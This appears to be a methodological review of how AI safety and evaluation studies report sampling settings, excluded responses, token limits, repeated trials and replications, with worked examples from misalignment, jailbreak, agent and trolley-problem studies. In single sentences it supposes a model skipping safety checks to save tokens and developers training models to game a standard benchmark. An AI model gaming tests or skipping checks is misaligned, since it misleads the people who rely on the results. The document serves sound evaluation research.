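*Position* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a dataset of aesthetic preferences, collected 1,200 responses, and excluded the 282 that its judge did not rate as coherent. The judge rated 54 of the remaining 918 as misaligned, so the paper reports a rate of 5.9%. As a share of all 1,200 responses, the rate is 4.5%. The gap is small, but the filter removed about five times as many responses as the judge found misaligned.

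Nadaf keeps incoherent answers in the total, which in effect counts them as not misaligned. This can hide a problem if training damages the model's coherence as well as its values. Take two imaginary models with 1,000 answers each:

| | Light training on bad data | Heavy training on bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 950 | 400 |
| Misaligned answers | 285 | 240 |
| Misaligned share of coherent answers | 30% | 60% |
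| Misaligned share of all answers | 28.5% | 24% |

By the measure in the last row, heavy training made the model slightly safer, even though most of its coherent answers are now misaligned. The measure in the row above can overstate misalignment, because a model that gives only one coherent answer in 100 would score 100% if that answer were misaligned. Publishing the number of coherent answers along with the rate solves both problems.

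Nadaf's main result doesn't depend on the filter. Blocking part of the model's internal activity during training reduced the misaligned share from 27.7% to zero, and the average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. If the filter had caused the fall in misalignment, coherence would have dropped.

Other exclusions can matter as much as the coherence rule. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) first removes answers that are mostly code or recipes in the experiments that trained on such material. It then removes answers with a coherence score of 50 or less, and finally those with no alignment score, including answers the judge labelled as refusals. If 100 coherent answers include 10 misaligned ones and 40 refusals, removing the refusals raises the misaligned rate from 10% to 17%.

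One version of the analysis also raises the coherence cut-off from 50 to 99. Cut-offs can matter more than expected on a 100-point scale. Nadaf found that the judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the misaligned rate depended mostly on how often it gave one particular score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recalculates its ranking of models over a grid of alignment and coherence cut-offs, which requires no new responses. If the order holds across the grid, readers can trust the ranking even when the exact rates depend on the cut-offs.

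### Agent runs that stop early

Agent runs have more ways to fail because they depend on tools, a test environment and a limit on steps or time. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ask for a count of failures by cause, such as refusals, endless loops, tool errors, environment errors and timeouts. They cite the paper on AgentBench, a set of agent tests, as one that includes a table of these counts. They also warn that a token limit can change what an agent does during a run, because the limit interacts with the rule for when the agent stops.

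Dropping unfinished runs is particularly misleading when an unsafe act can happen at any step. Suppose 100 runs are limited to 40 steps each. In the first 20 steps, 10 runs include an unsafe act. Then 30 others crash. Of the 60 that continue, 12 include an unsafe act before the end.

Counting the crashed runs as safe gives an unsafe rate of 22%. Dropping them gives 22 out of 70, or 31%, which is probably too high because it ignores the fact that all 30 crashed runs had been safe for 20 steps.

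Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early, and they solve it by calculating the risk for each period separately. Here the risk is 10% in the first half and 12 out of 60, or 20%, in the second. The chance that a run stays safe through both halves is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the unsafe rate is 28%. This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, assumes that the crashed runs would have continued like the others. If the unsafe behaviour tends to cause the crashes, the assumption fails, and the team has to use the bounds of 22% and 52% instead.

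### When a limit looks like a lack of ability

A well-known dispute in 2025 centred on output limits. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move within about 64,000 tokens.

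In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the output limit, but 13 disks take about 82,000, which exceeds it. Another puzzle, a river crossing, was impossible for six or more pairs of people with the boat provided, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. In a small trial, models nearly always succeeded when Lawsen asked them for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks.

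Shojaee and colleagues then removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs, and defended their remaining results by looking at where each solution went wrong. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, far below the limit. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move came at around move 40. In his corrected paper, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came before the limit but argues that models often stopped early to avoid a very long answer. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move near the start.

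Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to check whether random sampling had caused the errors. The model failed completely at eight disks, whereas with sampling it solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time and failed completely only at nine.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) mostly avoided the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi puzzles from about eight disks. Among river-crossing puzzles that had a solution, it reliably solved even one with 100 pairs. These results come from one model and ten trials per puzzle, so they only modestly suggest that the output limit explained the failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles but not those at eight disks. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence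 of what current models can do.

The same mistake could be serious in a test of dangerous abilities. If a model runs out of tokens halfway through a task and the team records a failure, the model looks less dangerous than it is.

### A fixed length or the full response

Even when no response fails, a team has to decide how much of each one to judge. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that changing the number of generated tokens could change an attack's success rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges then in use. They therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens, which was enough for the measured success rate to stabilize, and trained a judge less sensitive to length.

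Truncating responses can raise or lower the measured success rate, depending on the judge. If the judge only looks for refusal phrases, generating more of the same response can only lower the rate, because a phrase such as "I can't recommend this" may appear at the end of a harmful answer. A judge that looks for harmful instructions tends to find more of them in a longer text.

A fixed length takes less compute and applies the same limit to every model and attack. It may also be enough for HarmBench, which tests whether the model clearly tried to carry out the request. An answer can count as a success even if its instructions would not work, and an attempt is usually obvious well before token 512.

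One argument for judging the full response is that users read all of it. Some responses begin with a refusal and then comply, and Mazeika and colleagues used such responses to test their judge. A short limit would make them look like plain refusals. Fixed limits also go out of date. A limit of 512 tokens was ample for the models of 2024, but a reasoning model may use thousands before its answer begins.

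For reasoning models, a team also has to decide whether the reasoning is part of the response. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) labels only the final answer as a refusal or compliance. This is reasonable if users never see the reasoning. But anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, which may contain harmful instructions even if the final answer is a refusal.

It is usually better to set the token limit so high that hardly any response reaches it, and to store the full text. The team can then judge the whole response, and also judge its first 512 tokens to compare the results with older work. The exception is a product that limits the length of its replies. If users never see more than 300 tokens, for example, the team should judge those 300.

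## What papers leave out, and what happens when others repeat the work

A second team can repeat an experiment only if the first team published the choices described so far. Many authors leave out even the temperature. But when researchers have tried to repeat experiments on language models, missing code and unavailable models have stopped them more often than missing settings have.

### How often authors state their settings

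The clearest figures come from software engineering, where researchers test how well models write, translate and check code. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2026) examined 85 papers with language model experiments from two leading 2024 conferences. Of these, 29 (34%) reported the temperature, and only 14 (16%) reported other decoding parameters such as top-p or top-k. Eight didn't specify which model they used, calling it "ChatGPT" or just an "LLM".

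These figures mostly describe one of the two conferences, which supplied 78 of the papers. The other conference had 108 papers that used language models, but the researchers took only the seven with a badge for sharing their materials. The remaining 101 papers may well disclose less.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi read the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for models that answer directly. Two of the twelve fully disclosed their inference settings, nine did so partly, and one gave nothing useful. Most authors stated a temperature or mentioned greedy decoding, but they usually left out the seed, the token limit, the date of the runs and the software that ran the model.

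The standard for full disclosure was fairly low, since a paper had to state only how it sampled and how many times it ran each task. AgentBench, one of the two papers that passed, reports a temperature of zero and one run per task, but no seed, software or date. The auditors disagreed about whether that was enough. Under a stricter rule, only one of the twelve papers would have passed.

Authors are also often silent about repetition. Anand checked 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that compared AI systems using a language model as judge, and found that 19.8% said whether the evaluation had been run more than once. The caption of Anand's table gives the total as 92 papers. But 19.8% is 45 out of 227, and no whole number out of 92 gives that percentage, so 227 must be right. (The 92 probably come from an earlier, smaller sample, for which Anand reports 20.7%, or 19 out of 92.)

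A language model did the coding for this audit and had to quote the passage supporting each answer. A person who coded some of the papers without seeing the model's answers found a share of 16.7%, compared with the model's 20.0%, so the published figure may be slightly too high. Authors who don't mention repeating their evaluations may still have done so, but readers can't know.

| Audit | Information | Papers that gave it |
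|---|---|---|
| Angermeir and colleagues | temperature | 29 of 85 (34%) |
| Angermeir and colleagues | top-p, top-k or similar | 14 of 85 (16%) |
| Angermeir and colleagues | prompts or prompt templates | 50 of 85 (59%) |
| Anand | any measure of uncertainty | 104 of 227 (46%) |
| Anand | exact version of the judge | 88 of 227 (39%) |
| Anand | whether the evaluation was repeated | 45 of 227 (20%) |
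| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | full inference settings | 2 of 12 (17%) |

Repetition matters most when the claimed improvement is small. Anand found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, a test in which a judge scores chatbots' answers. Their median was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and the benchmark's usual 80 questions, a difference would have to be about 0.54 points to be reliably distinguishable from noise, and none of the 17 was that large.

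That threshold is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from a general-purpose scoring guide and a panel that included a deliberately weak judge. Some of the 17 improvements may well be real. But a second team could easily get the opposite result by chance, and neither team would know which result was right.

### What reviews of safety research have counted

Two reviews from 2026 examined how safety researchers report their work, but neither counted how many papers state the temperature. It is therefore unknown whether the share is higher or lower than the 34% in software engineering.

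*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) codes 210 safety benchmarks on nine features, such as whether the prompts are fixed and whether each conversation has only one turn. None of the nine concerns decoding settings. The closest is whether a benchmark's authors acknowledge uncertainty, which they did for 198 of the 210 (94%). Most did so in a disclaimer and typically reported a single figure without a confidence interval.

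The same review found that 166 benchmarks (79%) use the share of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Such a percentage is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the number of trials and how it handled failed responses, even for readers who don't plan to repeat the experiment.

In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed limitations or remaining risks in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. One person did all the coding, and with only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Papers also can't cite replications done after they are published. The result suggests that few alignment researchers arrange an independent check before publication, but it is weak evidence of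 how often others repeat the work later.

Navaie separately scored eight influential papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, against a list of proposed standards. All eight got zero for full reporting, which covers negative results, conflicts of interest and corrections. The scoring guide requires "sufficient experimental detail" but never mentions temperature or token limits, so a paper could get full marks without reporting them.

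Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their audit to take about an hour per paper. At that speed, one person could check the decoding settings in the papers for all 210 safety benchmarks in five or six weeks.

### What stops researchers from repeating a study

Angermeir and colleagues also tried to repeat the experiments. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 came with too little to use. That ruled out 50 papers, or 59%, regardless of which settings they reported. The researchers then limited themselves to studies of OpenAI's models. Eighteen of these seemed to have everything needed, but they could run only five, and none of the five was fully reproducible.

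These are the problems they met in the 18 studies, some of which had several:

| Problem | Studies affected |
|---|---|
| Missing scripts or other files | 6 |
| No versions given for supporting software | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Model no longer available | 5 (the text says "at least four") |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that could not run | 2 |
| No way to recover from errors during a run | 2 |
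| Discontinued online service | 1 |

No decoding setting appears on the list, so none of the 18 failures was traced to settings. This doesn't prove that settings were harmless, because a wrong temperature has no visible effect in a study that never runs, and the researchers didn't vary the settings in the five studies that did run. They also chose not to ask the original authors for help, so some missing files may still exist.

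The released code often contained settings that might be missing from the paper. Of the 18 studies, 15 set the temperature in their code, and ten set top-p and top-k. But the code of ten studies did not specify the exact model version.

Badges were little help in finding usable studies. The ACM, a professional society for computing, gives a "reusable" badge to papers whose code and data have been checked by reviewers. A year after the conferences, half of the papers with this badge did not meet its requirements.

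### The five studies that ran

Angermeir and colleagues ran one study 15 times and the other four 30 times each. They counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within the range that covered the middle 95% of the new runs. Some of their results were:

| Task and measure | Published figure | Range in new runs | Verdict on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% | not reproduced |
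| Summarising Java code, quality score | 16.96 | 18.95 to 19.63 | not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns, correct on first try | 11.8% | 7.5% to 9.2% | not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws, precision | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% | partly reproduced |
| Parsing logs from Mac computers, accuracy score | 0.881 | 0.896 to 0.902 | partly reproduced |

Under this rule, noisy experiments are more likely to count as reproduced than steady ones. Precision in the security study ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 runs of the same experiment, so almost any plausible figure would have passed. The log-parsing score hardly changed between runs, so even a gap of less than two points counted as a failure. Yet the log-parsing study was the closest match of the five, with 25 of its 32 results inside the range and most of the others just outside.

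Random sampling can't explain the gap in the translation study, where even the best of the 15 new runs succeeded on only 56% of Python programs. The original paper identified the model only as "GPT-4", so the second team had to guess the version. They also had to rebuild the software that compiled and ran the translated programs. A different model version or the rebuilt software could have caused the gap.

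The summarisation study shows that conclusions can change along with the numbers. The study had proposed a way of adding information to prompts. In the new runs, this method still slightly beat the standard prompts for Java but did worse than them for Python and PHP. Most of the original study had used a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn, and the paper had not given the exact version of the one model still available.

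The log-parsing study had fixed the model version, but five studies are too few to show that doing so leads to reproducible results. The researchers found no feature of a study that was associated with successful reproduction.

Cost was a small obstacle once the code worked. For each of four studies, 30 runs cost between $30 and $40, and 15 runs of part of the translation study cost about $450.

### Repeating a trolley-problem experiment

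One replication got different results from the original even though its conditions were close to ideal, with the same dated model version, prompt and default settings.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would send it down a track where it would kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Philosophers call sacrificing one person to save five the utilitarian choice.

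In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, made the utilitarian choice far more often than GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. They sent each question to each model 1,000 times. On the trolley problem, o1-mini answered "Yes" to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5% of the time. On the footbridge problem, the figures were 40.1% and 0%. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked whether better reasoning might make models more utilitarian.

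Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment in March 2026. GPT-4o now said "Yes" to pulling the lever 30.3% of the time. Nine days later, in a second round of 100 requests, it did so only 14% of the time:

| GPT-4o on the trolley problem | Original study | March 5, 2026 | March 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
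| Yes | 41.5% | 30.3% | 14% |
| No | 30.7% | 20.7% | 17% |
| Discussed it without a clear answer | 26.1% | 35.3% | 48% |
| Refused | 1.7% | 13.7% | 21% |
| Yes, as a share of clear answers | 57% | 59% | 45% |

The fall in the "Yes" rate is unlikely to be due to chance, since the first drop is more than five standard errors and the second more than three. The judge is also unlikely to have caused it. In a check of all 344 responses from March 5 labelled substantive but unclear, at most one could have counted as a clear answer.

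The last row of the table suggests that GPT-4o became less likely to give a clear answer, with little sign of a change in the balance between "Yes" and "No". The share of responses with a clear answer fell from 72% in the original study to 51% on March 5 and 31% on March 14. The balance stayed almost the same between the original study and March 5. The 45% in the final column is based on only 31 clear answers, so it is also consistent with no change in the balance.

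The decoding settings were probably not responsible. Neither study set a temperature, so both used OpenAI's default, which Himmelreich gives as 1.0. The comparison assumes that this default had not changed, which is a weakness of leaving the temperature unset. Neither study tried a second temperature, so the results don't show how much temperature would have mattered.

Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI's responses include a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the server configuration. It might have shown whether something had changed between the two dates, but Himmelreich hadn't saved it, so the cause remains unknown.

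The rate was steady within the first session, at 30.0% to 30.4% in each quarter of the 1,000 responses. This is evidence against changes in batch size as the cause, since batch size can change from one minute to the next. However, four independent batches of 250 would typically span about 6 points, not 0.4, so the responses may not have been fully independent.

GPT-4o's answers to the footbridge question hardly changed. It answered "Yes" 0.0% of the time in the original study and 0.1% in the replication. This fits the temperature experiments, where results were least stable when a model was almost evenly split between two responses.

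### Wording mattered more than the date

The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name, without describing it, and asked "Should I pull the lever?" The March 14 round also tried other wordings, with 100 requests for each. These are the shares of "Yes" answers on the trolley problem:

| Model | Original wording | Problem described in full | "Is it morally permissible…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
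| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% |

The large gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappears with either new wording. GPT-4o scored low under the original wording mainly because there were requests it would not answer clearly. Swapping "Yes or No" for "No or Yes" did not change its score.

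GPT-4o-mini's 100% score without reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that reasoning makes models utilitarian, because the model may simply tend to answer "Yes". When the question was reversed, so that "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone, it still answered "Yes" 91% of the time. The two reasoning models passed this check, never answering "Yes" to the reversed question.

The footbridge results give the original hypothesis some support. When the prompt described the situation in full, o3-mini chose to push 71% of the time and o3 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. The original wording had mostly hidden this difference, because o3-mini refused to answer it 86% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini called pushing morally permissible in 92% of its responses to the third wording, more than either reasoning model.

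The replication covers only one company's models and questions that require a yes or no answer. But its main finding on the trolley problem rests on a gap of more than 80 points for a single model, far too large to be due to sampling chance. Himmelreich concludes that tests of models' moral views need several wordings and more than one date. Reporting the temperature would not have revealed that the results depend on wording and date.

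### Models that disappear or change

An experiment can't be repeated exactly once its model is no longer available, even if every setting was recorded. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by the time of the trolley replication, so Himmelreich used o3-mini, its closest successor. On the original footbridge prompt, o1-mini had answered "Yes" 40.1% of the time, while o3-mini did so 3.4% of the time. Nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the change of model rather than from anything else that changed since the first study.

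Models can be retired within months, as half of those in Sarkar's study of rankings were. Withdrawn models also affected four or five of the 18 software engineering studies, and this was the only problem on that list specific to commercial language models.

The software engineering replications don't support treating old results as a minimum for what newer models will score. Scores on some tasks rose, but the success rate for translating Python programs fell from about 80% to about 50%. In a safety test, a newer model could be more or less likely to refuse, so a different result from it doesn't show whether the original was right.

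Providers can also replace the model behind a short name such as "gpt-4o". Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two papers written six months apart may both report results for "gpt-4o" but describe different models. Giving the date of the runs at least lets readers check which version the provider was using. The version doesn't always change. In March 2026, "gpt-4o" still led to the same August 2024 version that Pfeffer and colleagues had tested, but readers know this only because Himmelreich recorded which model each response came from.

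Using a dated version of a model is safer, and OpenAI promises that such a "pinned model is stable". Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test this promise but found too few studies that used a fixed version. The trolley replication tests it better, and its results are evidence against relying on the promise alone. The model itself may well have stayed the same while something around it changed, but the effect is the same for a researcher who can reach the model only through OpenAI's servers.

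Tests of agents have a similar weakness in the computer environment where the agent works. Researchers often share this environment as a packaged file with a name and a label, and its maintainers can later attach the same label to different contents. A digest, a code calculated from the contents, would expose the change, but none of the eight agent papers in the audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave one.

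Open models avoid most of these problems because a team can keep a copy and run it indefinitely. Half of the 85 software engineering papers didn't include an open model for comparison. Including one would let later researchers repeat at least part of the experiment, but it can't replace tests of commercial models, since many safety questions are about the particular systems people use.

### What released transcripts can repair

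Transcripts are the stored prompts and responses from an experiment. They allow other researchers to repeat the analysis even when they can't repeat the experiment:

| What the paper left out | Can transcripts supply it? |
|---|---|
| The rule for counting refusals and unclear answers | Yes, by scoring the responses again under any rule |
| The number of trials, or a correct margin of error | Yes, if each response is matched to its prompt |
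| A mean rate or best-of-n rate | Yes, if the team kept every trial and did not stop at the first success |
| Failed or repeated runs | Only if the team kept them |
| The token limit | Often roughly, because truncated responses stop at about the same length |
| Temperature and top-p | Directly if the requests are stored, otherwise only by estimation |
| The exact model version | Only if the stored responses include it |
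| A change in the provider's servers | Only if the provider reports one and the team saved the report |
| Behaviour with another prompt or setting | No |

Rescoring the same responses under a different rule can change a result considerably. GPT-4o often began its answer to the trolley problem with "I'm sorry" and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich followed the original study and counted such responses as unclear answers, which gave a refusal rate of 13.7%. Counting them as refusals raised the rate to 43.6% for the same 1,000 responses. The shares of "Yes" and "No" were the same under both rules.

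With an open model, a reader can even estimate a missing temperature. Running the model over a stored prompt and response gives the score of every possible token at each step. The best estimate is the value of T that makes the chosen tokens most likely, which means the value that maximises

Σ_t [z_t / T − log Σ_j exp(z_tj / T)]

Here z_t is the score of the token chosen at step t, and z_tj is the score of token j at that step. In the three-token example from the first section, the lowest-scoring token has a 2% chance at temperature 0.5 and a 19% chance at temperature 2, so a few hundred draws would easily be enough to distinguish the two temperatures. The formula holds only if no other setting changed the probabilities. If top-k or top-p was in use, unlikely tokens would be missing from the responses, and the estimate would have to account for that.

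This doesn't work for most commercial models, because outsiders can't get the full set of scores. For those models, readers have to find the temperature in the code or the stored requests. If the code leaves the temperature unset, as it did for the judge in the Japanese safety tests, readers also need to know what the provider's default was on the day of the experiment.

Transcripts can't show what a model would have done in trials that nobody ran. If a team drew one response per prompt, reanalysis can't produce a best-of-100 rate for each prompt. If it used only one wording, the transcripts can't show whether another wording would have reversed the result, as it did for GPT-4o. A second team can run the missing trials only until the provider retires the model. After that, the stored responses are the only evidence left of how it behaved.

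## Standard settings or full disclosure

Researchers who want more comparable results disagree about how to get them. The field could agree on one set of decoding settings and one headline number, as HarmBench and JailbreakBench tried to do with greedy decoding. Or researchers could keep choosing for themselves, provided they publish every choice and a record of every trial. Model providers have already removed part of the choice, since many of the newest models no longer let anyone set a temperature.

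### The case for one standard

A common standard lets readers compare results from different papers without further work. Disclosure alone doesn't achieve this. A reader can learn that Huang and colleagues gave one attack 392 responses per request and the other only one, but knowing this doesn't make 89% and 31% comparable.

A standard also limits what authors can do after seeing their results, whereas an author who only has to disclose the settings can describe one version of a study completely and never mention the others. Preregistration, in which a team publishes its plan before collecting data, would also help, but only if teams follow their plans.

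Disclosure rules are also hard to enforce. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed rules, but it advises reviewers to treat missing settings as a minor revision and rarely as a reason to reject a paper. This is fair to authors, who can usually supply the missing details, but it gives them little reason to record everything from the start. The guidelines also cite a review by Evertz and colleagues of 72 peer-reviewed papers on security and software engineering. Every paper had at least one pitfall specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found.

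### The case for letting authors choose

A single number can't serve every purpose, since a mean rate and a best-of-n rate answer different questions.

Standard decoding settings would also leave other large differences in place. Baltes and colleagues cite research by Sclar and colleagues in which prompt format alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so a standard format would favour some models over others.

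Standards also go out of date. Claude models since Opus 4.7 split text into tokens differently, and the same text can now take up to 35% more tokens, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. HarmBench's limit of 512 tokens might therefore hold only as much text as 379 tokens did before.

Developers may also train their models to do well on whatever measure becomes standard. Suppose the standard is one greedy response per prompt, and a model's logit for complying is 0.5 higher than its logit for refusing on every prompt. If training reverses that gap, the official compliance rate falls from 100% to 0%. By the two-token formula given earlier, the rate users see at temperature 1 falls only from 62% to 38%.

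A best-of-100 rate would be harder to game in this way. To lower it to 10%, a developer would have to reduce the chance of compliance to about 0.1% per trial, which would also make the model much safer for ordinary users. But a developer could still train on the benchmark's prompts, so any standard needs some prompts that developers never see.

Cost is a problem for a standard that requires many trials. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. At 5,000 output tokens per response, including reasoning, one trial on each of 100 prompts costs $20 and ten trials on each cost $200. At 200,000 output tokens per agent run, ten runs on each of 40 scenarios cost $3,200, not counting input. A university group could afford the prompt test for a dozen models,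 but perhaps not the agent test.

Most of these objections apply to standard settings more than to standard ways of reporting. A journal could require every paper to give a mean rate and a best-of-10 rate at each provider's default settings, with an exception for expensive agent runs. Readers could then compare two figures across papers, and authors could still study other settings and report any other results they liked.

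### Providers have narrowed the choice

Greedy decoding can no longer be the standard for all models. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic also says that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out all three settings.

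Google withdrew the same settings in stages. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. On July 21, 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k. Two models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the settings, and Google announced that future generations would return an error instead. Its instructions for moving to Gemini 4, the current generation, tell developers to remove all three.

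| Model | What happens to a custom temperature | Default reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | the request returns an error | high |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic tells developers not to send one | high |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | the model ignores it | medium |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen | Google tells developers not to send one | high |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Google tells developers not to send one | medium |

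OpenAI's general reference page lists a temperature range of 0 to 2, but the company's o-series reasoning models accepted only a temperature of 1.

A team that wants equal temperatures could run its other models at 1.0 to match Claude. This doesn't work for Gemini. Google says that the model "manages its own sampling", so outsiders can't tell which temperature it uses or whether that temperature changes. The team can still compare each model at its default settings. That comparison shows how the products differ for users, but not how much of the difference comes from sampling.

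Repeated trials are now the main way to deal with randomness in these models. Gemini 4 no longer returns several responses to one request, so each trial needs its own request. Tamba made a judge's verdicts more repeatable by setting its temperature to zero, but a team that uses one of these models as a judge has to collect several verdicts and combine them.

Google suggests making output more repeatable by giving the model a system instruction with explicit rules. This could help a judge, whose instructions are part of the measuring method. It is a poor solution for the model being tested, because an instruction about how to respond changes the behaviour the team wants to measure.

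### A setting in the code may not reach the model

Software that ignores a setting without returning an error can lead a careful author to report a false one. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes an example from its service, which passes requests on to many companies' models. If a request to Claude Sonnet 5 includes a temperature, OpenRouter ignores the temperature and the request succeeds. The same request sent directly to Anthropic returns an error, which at least alerts the team to the problem. A team using OpenRouter could send temperature zero, receive responses sampled at the default, and report greedy decoding in good faith.

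Software can also drop a temperature setting of zero through a common programming mistake, which is to treat the number zero as a missing value. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) reports this fault in the company's own software for building agents. The software ignored an explicit zero, so Claude ran at the provider's default of about 1.0. Agno fixed the fault in May 2026, but papers that used earlier versions may report the wrong temperature.

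A team could catch many such errors by sending one open-ended prompt 20 times and comparing the openings of the responses. Under greedy decoding the openings should nearly always match, as the first 102 tokens did in all 1,000 of the Feynman responses. If the openings differ within the first few words, the setting probably had no effect.

The model's name can mislead readers too. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Code that named the older model kept working, so a team that ran half its trials before the change and half after could have mixed two models without noticing. Teams should therefore save any model version returned with a response, as well as the one they requested.

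### Reasoning effort and token budgets

As the temperature setting disappears, reasoning effort becomes the most important setting to report for many models. It controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Current Claude models have five levels, from low to max, and Gemini 4 models have three or four.

Effort is harder to standardise than temperature, which has the same mathematical definition for every model. Each provider decides what "high" effort means and can change it. Anthropic changed the number of tokens for each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. At the same level, Claude Opus 5.5 tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The default also fell from high to medium, so a team that tested both models without setting the effort would have compared them at different levels. It is better to set the level explicitly and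 report how many tokens each model used, because readers can compare token counts more easily than effort labels.

Anthropic offers two kinds of token limit. The ordinary limit is invisible to the model. A task budget, available on some Claude models, is a suggested limit for a whole agent run. The model receives a running count of its remaining tokens and adjusts its work to fit. Anthropic warns that a model with too small a budget may do a task less thoroughly. It might also skip safety checks to save tokens, although none of the experiments described so far tests this. If a paper says only "we limited the model to 50,000 tokens", readers can't tell which kind of limit it used.

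Settings that work for one model can fail for a newer one. Telling Claude Fable 5.1 to answer without deliberating usually stopped it from reasoning, so it could answer within a small token limit. Anthropic found that the same instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. A test that worked on Fable 5.1 could therefore get responses with no text from Fable 5.2.

When Anthropic's safety filters decline a request to Opus 5.5, the server returns a success status, and a separate field gives the reason for stopping and the policy area. Code that checks only for errors would miss the refusal. A team that saves the field can count filtered requests separately from refusals the model wrote.

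### What existing guidance asks for

Baltes and colleagues developed their guidelines with a group of 22 researchers, and they distinguish what authors "must" do from what they "should" do. For commercial models, authors must report every part of the configuration they can see and acknowledge what they can't. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, writing for political scientists, put more emphasis on repeated runs. The table combines their requests with some from the safety and evaluation research described earlier:

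| What to report | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| Model version, configuration and date of the runs | Baltes and colleagues (must) |
| Temperature and other sampling settings of a judge | Baltes and colleagues (must) |
| That the team chose temperature zero for repeatability, and how this may affect quality | Baltes and colleagues (should) |
| All prompts | Baltes and colleagues (must, except for confidential material); Timoneda and Vallejo Vera |
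| The centre and spread of results over repeated runs | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera |
| Responses per prompt, with failures counted in the same unit | Kaur |
| Failed agent runs, by cause | Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
| The judge's accuracy for each model and attack | Chouldechova and colleagues |

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask that a replication find the same distribution of results. Two teams checking for this need to decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. Suppose they choose a margin of 5 percentage points and use the same 100 prompts, with the variances from the earlier example where the mean rate was 20%. With ten trials per prompt, the 95% interval for the difference between their rates extends about 3 points either way. If the teams get 20% and 21%, the interval runs from −2 to 4 points, which is within the margin, so the replication succeeds.

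With one trial per prompt, the interval extends nearly 10 points either way. The replication would then fail the test even if both teams got exactly 20%, because the interval would include differences of more than 5 points. The absence of a significant difference shouldn't count as a successful replication, since small experiments would then pass most easily.

Passing the test doesn't show that the original result was right, since two teams that use the same faulty judge will agree with each other.

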